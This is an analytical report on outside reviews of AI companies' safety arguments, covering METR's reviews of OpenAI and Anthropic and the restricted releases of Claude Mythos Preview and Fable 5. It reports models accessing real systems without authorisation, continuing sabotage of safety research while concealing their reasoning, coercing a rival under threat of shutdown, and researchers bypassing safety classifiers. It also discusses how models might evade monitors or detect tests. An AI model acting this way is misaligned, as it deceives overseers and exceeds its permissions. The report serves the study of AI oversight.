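Whether any of this advice would have mattered depends on what OpenAI requires for a High rating. METR had asked the company to state and justify its criteria, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI said it had implemented this recommendation by clarifying the criteria and keeping ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR considered the recommendation only partly addressed, which probably explains why OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as implemented and METR counted eight.

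OpenAI had answered by citing its "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after publication, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR had asked OpenAI only to make its criteria clear, not to let METR judge whether they were right.

The published scores are ambiguous without the criteria. METR stated that o3 had beaten experts on three tests. For the know-how questions, this is true only if the mark is the 80th-percentile expert's score, because o3 fell short of the experts' consensus. In the model card, OpenAI describes the 54% mark on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus, but in the paper it describes the same mark as the 80th-percentile expert's score. OpenAI published an indicative mark for the new protocol test, but did not explain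 how it combines results when a model passes some tests and fails others, as gpt-oss did.

An ordinary system card would have left out most of this disagreement. For o3, OpenAI published outside testers' findings but not the changes they had asked for. With gpt-oss, readers can see some of the requests and answers, and can compare OpenAI's account with METR's. METR's account supports OpenAI's on most points, and agrees that the company at least partly addressed all of METR's six urgent recommendations. The comparison also shows that METR reviewed the method without endorsing SAG's conclusion. When OpenAI described the review in November, it said that outsiders had identified "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed", but did not mention that METR still considered one of them open.

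METR published its account on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release. It needed OpenAI's approval first, as it had for its GPT-5 report. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November require the same approval for outside assessors' research and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR did not change its conclusions during OpenAI's review, but it made one material cut. Its discussion of the missing criteria had mentioned differences between the paper's early draft and the published version, and OpenAI asked METR to remove this because drafts are confidential. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in some way relevant to the criteria, but they don't know how.

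## Anthropic's risk reports: outside reviewers assess the company's argument

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic sent METR a draft of its whole argument that Claude Opus 4 and an update, Opus 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and asked METR to assess the argument publicly. This was a broader job than the one OpenAI gave METR that summer, which was to criticise its experiments on gpt-oss. METR did not consider whether gpt-oss was safe enough to release.

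A test gives a company one piece of evidence, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. To judge risk, the company has to combine many such pieces with assumptions about what a dangerous model would do and how soon staff would notice. Someone who reviews the whole argument can question those assumptions and ask about things that no test of the model would reveal, such as how the company trained it or how it monitors the copies its own staff use. The reviewer may also find that a conclusion is probably true but that the company has not shown why.

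The drawback is that the reviewer depends on the company for most of the facts. The reviews have also come late, as the dates in METR's list of updates show.

| METR's assessment | Models covered | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage | Opus 4 (released 22 May 2025) and Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 28 October 2025 |
| Report on sabotage | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 March 2026 |
| February report, section on automated research | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | 8 May 2026 |
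| Test of Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | 22 September 2026 |
| August report, section on misalignment | Models up to 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
| August report, section on automated research | Models up to 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

All five reviews appeared after Anthropic had released the public models they covered, so they could not have changed those releases. They could at most influence how Anthropic handled models already in use and how it argued for the next one. Only the test of Opus 5.5 took place before a release.

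### The pilot on Opus 4

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which now requires regular risk reports. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model leaving hidden flaws in code, poisoning the data used to train its successors, or distorting decisions inside a major government.

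Anthropic's argument relied on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. A model would probably need both abilities and persistent dangerous goals to do catastrophic harm, so the argument could still hold if one of the claims was weak.

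METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It also agreed that the overall risk was very low.

METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards for autonomy. It could also talk to Apollo Research about the early version of Opus 4 that Apollo had advised Anthropic not to deploy. Anthropic filled out an assurance checklist similar to OpenAI's for GPT-5.

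This time METR tried to check the answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is very little evidence, but the method is good because a company has a harder time misleading a reviewer who can question its staff separately.

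The most useful discovery came from a follow-up question about the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down. A monitor that reads its reasoning would then miss them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider who only tested the model could hardly have discovered this.

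An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version lists nine minor and three significant ones, mainly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the issues in the earlier version. METR calls an issue significant if it adds real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

Two of the three significant issues concerned what a model can do without reasoning in writing. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad motive might not be a complex task, and that training could make it almost instinctive. Recognising a test might be just as easy, in which case the model could behave well whenever Anthropic ran the behavioural checks that its argument relied on heavily.

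The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, especially undermining safety research and poisoning training data. METR thought current models could conceivably carry these out if a company took no precautions.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The argument therefore relied heavily on the model's weak abilities. That is reassuring about Opus 4, but this part of the argument is the most likely to fail for better models. METR anticipated this problem and recommended that Anthropic find ways to put an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

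Confidentiality caused few problems in the pilot. Anthropic (2025) removed text that it thought would help people misuse models or that was too commercially sensitive, and asked METR to judge whether the cuts were appropriate. METR found them small and justified. When METR asked for a summary of some removed material that had affected its judgment of the models' abilities, Anthropic added one. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

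### Opus 4.6: confidence that came from the release

The next review covered Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the version of Anthropic's argument dated 11 February. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

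METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with Anthropic's reasoning this time, and thought several supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It mainly objected that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which checks for bad behaviour and hidden goals, might not be sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

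Anthropic had missed something more serious. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth after noticing, while gathering transcripts for METR in August, that the search had missed some transcripts.

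The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about it when it argued in February that the model was safe, and METR could not have taken it into account in March. Since the model had been told that the systems were simulated, the incident is not good evidence of hidden goals. But it supports METR's suspicion that Anthropic did not fully understand how its models behaved. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

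METR also acknowledged that it was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, since millions of ordinary uses can reveal problems that a few hundred tests do not. But nobody has such evidence before a release, so if Anthropic had needed METR's approval to launch Opus 4.6, METR would have had to decide with less confidence or ask for more experiments.

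### The staff survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February was the first under the new policy. METR reviewed the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR published its review in May and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

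Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. Anthropic had used staff opinion before, when it asked four researchers whether Opus 4 could replace a junior colleague. METR thought the new survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Too few people had taken part in the survey. Suppose a company asks 15 researchers whether a model can do their work, and all of them say no. If they are a random sample, the share of all its researchers who would say yes could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. (If 18% would say yes, a random sample of 15 would all say no about one time in 20, since 0.82^15 is about 0.05.) Survey volunteers are also rarely a random sample.

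The answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even a large survey would have this calibration problem, because it would measure what staff believe about the model, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

In summarising the results, Anthropic also mistakenly counted one respondent's blank answer as a no, which METR rated a significant issue. Such an error matters more in a small survey meant to rule out a danger than in a large opinion poll, because one well-informed yes could be more important than many noes. For example, one researcher may have found a way to hand most of their work to the model that colleagues have not tried. Anthropic could not tell from a blank answer whether the respondent had anything like this in mind.

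METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, when a model could speed up AI research substantially long before it replaced the researchers. If AI progress doubles in pace, a company has half as long to notice new dangers and prepare for them, even if people still do the most important work. This objection would have applied even if the survey had been perfect.

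METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely only on Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded by what had emerged since the release. Its own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research required in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

The poor evidence matters even though the model turned out to be safe, because a company that relies on such evidence can also reach a wrong answer, and nobody will notice until after the release. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and different framing. It also wanted Anthropic to report evidence that would show sooner if AI progress were speeding up.

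The review led to changes in the report. Anthropic sent METR proposed revisions, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account, as it had for the sabotage report in March. Each time, METR published both reviews and told readers to rely on the first, which assessed Anthropic's original argument. That was sensible, because readers who saw only the second review would learn less about how well Anthropic reasons before anyone corrects it.

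### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The company called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that it did not plan to sell.

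Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August makes eight main claims about misalignment, up from three in the pilot. Anthropic still argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, but several of the new claims concern what would happen if a model did misbehave. For instance, Anthropic argues that harm from misalignment it already knows about is likely to be mitigated. Reviewers therefore have to assess the company's monitoring and security as well as the model.

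Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had looked at more evidence when it reviewed the much simpler argument for Opus 4.

Anthropic could also have vetoed this review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. After hearing from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes, mostly to wording, and kept their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced deeper access for independent evaluators. But a right of veto can distort the public record even if a company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews that the company allowed. METR's record of publishing critical reviews is some reassurance, since Anthropic allowed them.

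METR did not publish a review of the section on chemical and biological weapons, which contained what The Next Web considered the most serious disclosure. Anthropic revealed that the biological-weapons classifiers it introduced with Opus 4 had not run on conversations with contractors, of which there were 133 million, until April 2026. Outside experts had tested how hard the classifiers were to fool, but such tests can't show whether a company has left the classifiers off for some conversations.

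In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi admitted he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it did not have to. He added the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Ordinary readers have to trust that it wasn't, but a reviewer with the private version of the report can check.

Anthropic's policy allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of the August report, but the Trust had not done so. METR's work on the report therefore depended on Anthropic's willingness to arrange it.

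### Ten business days with Opus 5.5

METR was able to examine one Claude model before its release that autumn. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a company called Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before its launch on 22 September.

METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days through the developer interface. METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It gave the model five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment.

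Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. The summary appeared in the system card on launch day. METR said it had not set out to verify whether Opus 5.5 had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

In the same document, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". The wording is careful, but a reader could easily take it as an endorsement, which METR had not offered. Many findings would be consistent with a model just below a threshold or just above it.

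Anthropic relied on its August risk report to conclude that the misalignment risk from Opus 5.5 was low. METR published its review of the report's misalignment section four weeks after the launch, and its review of the section on automated research two weeks after that. The report therefore helped justify the release before the public could read outside reviewers' assessments of it. Anthropic may have heard METR's views privately, since METR staff were already working at the company.

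### Inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This gave them a view much closer to an employee's than any earlier review had. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work amounted to about two and a half full-time positions. Its staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

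METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based largely on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the index had risen before and after October 2025:

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
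|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last row is lower, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many benchmarks, so small differences in those scores are becoming harder to interpret.

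METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but some researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR made a narrower claim about well-specified tasks, and was unsure how far progress on these carries over to the less tidy work people do.

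### Had Anthropic crossed its early warning threshold?

METR used the same access to review the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement was more serious than the one in May because it concerned Anthropic's judgment of what the models could do.

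*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave somewhat different impressions of the speed-up from AI. In public, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, but one still below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

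The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such figures. It matters only because Anthropic's policy attaches extra duties, including outside review of heavily redacted reports, to models that have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's public statement accurately described its best guess but hid something readers needed to know, which is that Anthropic itself thought a doubling was plausible.

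The question is hard to settle because METR's November estimates can support opposite determinations. METR's best guess was that progress is twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 1), which is below the threshold. If progress is three times as fast, which would not have surprised METR, the same share gives 2.6 times (1 + 0.8 × 2), which is above it. This calculation simplifies by adding the causes together, and it uses figures from October instead of July.

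### The evidence that Anthropic removed

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that the public version leaves out a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could freely share its main conclusions and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

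Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. If a company has found out which parts of research AI speeds up most, publishing the details could help its competitors move faster too, which would increase the risk METR was studying. But the same reason could justify hiding almost anything informative about AI research, so it doesn't help readers judge whether a particular redaction was necessary or just convenient.

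In the pilot a year earlier, METR had found Anthropic's redactions small and justified. This time, it conceded that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa attributes the main conclusion to most, but not all, of the METR staff involved.

Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. The two had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the result is still missing.

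### Independence and authority

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September 2026, argued that METR lacks independence and authority. The criticism about authority is much harder to answer.

METR can defend its financial independence fairly well, since it takes no payment from developers for its assessments. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to need their fees. Its reviews also showed independence. It told Anthropic that a published argument did not support its conclusion, and later that the company might have crossed one of its own thresholds.

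But METR depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its access in future. One member of the November team also had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer before declining it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Those are the right precautions, but such conflicts are likely to recur because the people best able to assess an AI company are often people it would like to hire.

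The critics are right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. METR can only persuade the company privately or criticise it publicly, and it has not claimed otherwise. It said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

METR's reviews have been useful even though it lacks authority. A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Opus 4, and Anthropic discovered a security incident it had missed while preparing transcripts for METR. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. These discoveries are the best argument for embedding reviewers in a company, because a reviewer who only receives a finished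 report can find gaps in its reasoning but has little chance of noticing a problem the company doesn't know it has.

Embedded reviewers could also solve the timing problem. METR began work at Anthropic almost six weeks before the release of Opus 5.5. A permanent team could follow a model through training and object while the company could still make changes, without having to wait for a draft and agree new terms before asking for evidence. METR had been asking for earlier involvement since its test of o3. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with four companies in which METR tried a similar approach.

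Giving a reviewer more access also makes the public more dependent on that reviewer. Anyone could test Opus 4.6 after its release and compare the results with METR's, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's work from the autumn of 2026. A second reviewer with the same access, preferably one that a government or the Long-Term Benefit Trust had chosen, could examine the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors. This would be especially useful here because METR's own staff did not all interpret the evidence the same way.

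## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6: restricted releases in 2026

METR's reviews led Anthropic to revise its reports but did not keep any of its models off the market. Other judgments limited releases in 2026. In April, Anthropic chose to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two newer models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

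### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and attributed the restriction largely to the model's hacking skills. In the company's tests, the model could independently find and exploit zero-day flaws, which a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Because this skill could help attackers break into systems as well as help defenders repair them, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only security work.

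One of the tests used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned such flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly every successful run relied on the same two flaws. But when Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

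Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview even though its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to, as the company stated in a footnote. Under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not from hacking. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from new weapons would have stayed low even if it had released the model to everyone.

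In the forum discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one participant took the footnote to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. Another thought Anthropic might have meant only that the model was dangerous in one specific way, not because of its general abilities. Even if the second reading is right, the policy did not cover the danger that Anthropic thought most urgent. OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for hacking, so either would have had to make a formal determination about a model like this. Anthropic's restriction was probably the right decision, but the company could have lifted it at any time without meeting a published standard.

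Anthropic's closest judgment under the policy was whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for automated research, which a model does if it compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic found that its models' scores had recently been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the start of the faster period. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the change to advances by human researchers. It concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

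Anthropic's staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that this would not double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply a power of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast (4^0.19). The conclusion depends heavily on that power, which Anthropic could only estimate.

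Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but its own staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the card appeared. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing this, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. It later acknowledged that it had found some oversights late in its evaluations, and that these had put it at risk of underestimating its models' abilities.

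### Outside tests of early versions

METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested Mythos Preview before its release. Anthropic also gave the model to government bodies and other outside groups, but did not name most of them when it reported their results.

| Test | Version and time | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| METR: long software tasks | Early version, limited period in March | Time horizon of at least 16 hours |
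| Unnamed tester: an unpublished machine-learning problem | Early version, "severely time constrained" | Found 4 of 5 key insights; Opus 4.6 found 2 |
| Unnamed tester: attacks on simulated networks | Early version, with a limit on how much text it could process | First model to complete a corporate network attack; failed on an industrial one |
| Unnamed tester: sabotage of safety research | Two unreleased checkpoints | Never started sabotage unprompted; continued it in 12% of cases, then 7% in the later checkpoint |
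| Andon Labs: competing vending businesses | Earlier version only | More aggressive than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR published the estimate on 8 May, a month after the model's release, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Such an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, much of it spent adapting software and repairing broken tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

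The sabotage test revealed a larger weakness than Anthropic's staff had expected, and the company called the result disappointing. The tester gave the model a record in which it appeared to have begun undermining safety research, then watched whether it would continue. Opus 4.6 continued in 3% of cases. When Mythos Preview continued, its output differed from its private reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, which suggests that Mythos Preview was hiding what it was doing. A model would rarely meet this situation in ordinary use, but it might if an earlier copy had left a tampered project unfinished.

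Andon Labs tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview in a simulation where it had to earn more than its rivals or face a shutdown. The model made a competitor depend on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to control the competitor's prices. Anthropic regretted not giving Andon Labs the final model, which it thought would have behaved somewhat better, but it had no similar test of its own to confirm this.

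Tests of early versions can also underrate a model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. This early version of Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial systems. But Epoch AI later reported that, in the institute's tests, the version released to Anthropic's partners completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

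The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The institute was confident only that it could succeed against small, weakly defended systems that an attacker already had access to.

Anthropic wrote that it had incorporated the outside findings into its overall risk assessment, but it cited its own tests when explaining the restriction. Although the outside hacking results supported the decision, nothing Anthropic published suggests that an outsider first proposed the restriction or that Anthropic would have released the model more widely without the outside findings.

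### How large the leap in hacking was

Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on two skills separately. An attacker must first find a flaw and then develop an exploit, which uses the flaw to make a system do something it should not.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had understandably seen little difference between the two models, because several early comparisons used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

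The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. After the release, 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in free use of its models, so part of the increase may have come from people searching harder. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model improved on earlier ones more by judging which flaws were serious and reducing false alarms than by finding flaws they would have missed.

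Disclosures kept rising. In June the same kind of count reached about 1,550, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview (Epoch AI, 2026). The increase fits Anthropic's case for giving defenders access first, since companies have to repair flaws before attackers exploit them, but it can't show how many attacks the restriction prevented.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that making them widely available would probably force organisations to fix flaws much faster. The findings support Anthropic's decision in April, but Epoch AI published them on 11 June, two days after Anthropic began selling a public version of a similar model.

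### Clearing Opus 4.8 by comparison

Before that, on 28 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 to the public. The company cleared the model partly by arguing that it "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Mythos Preview, and that its catastrophic risks therefore remained low. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment on how the new model affected Anthropic's existing risk analysis.

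Anthropic's policy requires a new risk analysis only for a significantly more capable model, which encourages this kind of comparison. Mythos Preview already had an analysis, so Opus 4.8 did not need its own, even though Opus 4.8 was the most capable Claude model the public could use. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 and published its reasoning anyway.

The argument is strongest for automated research. If Mythos Preview cannot dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, a weaker model that the same staff could use probably can't either. But any mistake in the Mythos Preview assessment would carry over to the weaker model's, and Anthropic had been less sure of its conclusion about automated research for Mythos Preview than for any earlier model.

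For other dangers, it matters who can use a model as well as how capable it is. Mythos Preview went to a small group of vetted organisations, while anyone could use Opus 4.8, including staff at other AI companies and governments. Anthropic accounted for this wider access when it assessed the risk from misalignment. It considered two additional ways Opus 4.8 could cause harm, by undermining research at other AI developers and by distorting decisions inside major governments, but still judged the overall risk to be low.

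Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, which was already public, gave Anthropic more useful evidence about hacking risk than comparing it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release. A model can be substantially weaker than Mythos Preview and still help attackers, so a comparison with it could not show that Opus 4.8 was safe. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 at most hacking tests, and with safeguards it performed about the same.

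### The same class of model reaches the public

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months.

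Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public without deciding that its underlying abilities were harmless. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing partners, and relied on classifiers to block dangerous requests to Fable 5. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 passed questions on cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's clearance of Opus 4.8 therefore mattered for Fable 5 too, because an attacker blocked by the classifiers could still get help from Opus 4.8.

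In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. This annoyed some legitimate users.

In April, Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview based on what the model could do, and being too cautious would mainly have cost it sales. But when it released Fable 5, it had to be right about how well its classifiers would hold up once the public could attack them. The US government questioned that judgment within three days.

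### The government as an outside judge

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government voluntary access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order did not create a licensing system, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one unless an existing or new law authorized it.

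Ten days later the government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls that required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also said that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

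If Anthropic's account is right, the withdrawal did little to protect anyone from the specific problem in the report, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but comparing models is a sensible way to judge how serious a bypass is. The government may have worried more about what other methods would reveal, which it could hardly have determined in the three days between the launch and the order.

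Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

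The government's judgment affected a release more directly than any other outside judgment had. METR and Apollo could only advise Anthropic, while the government could make the company withdraw a model and influence when the model returned. But the government acted after the release, on a narrow finding, and without a published standard for which bypasses justified a withdrawal.

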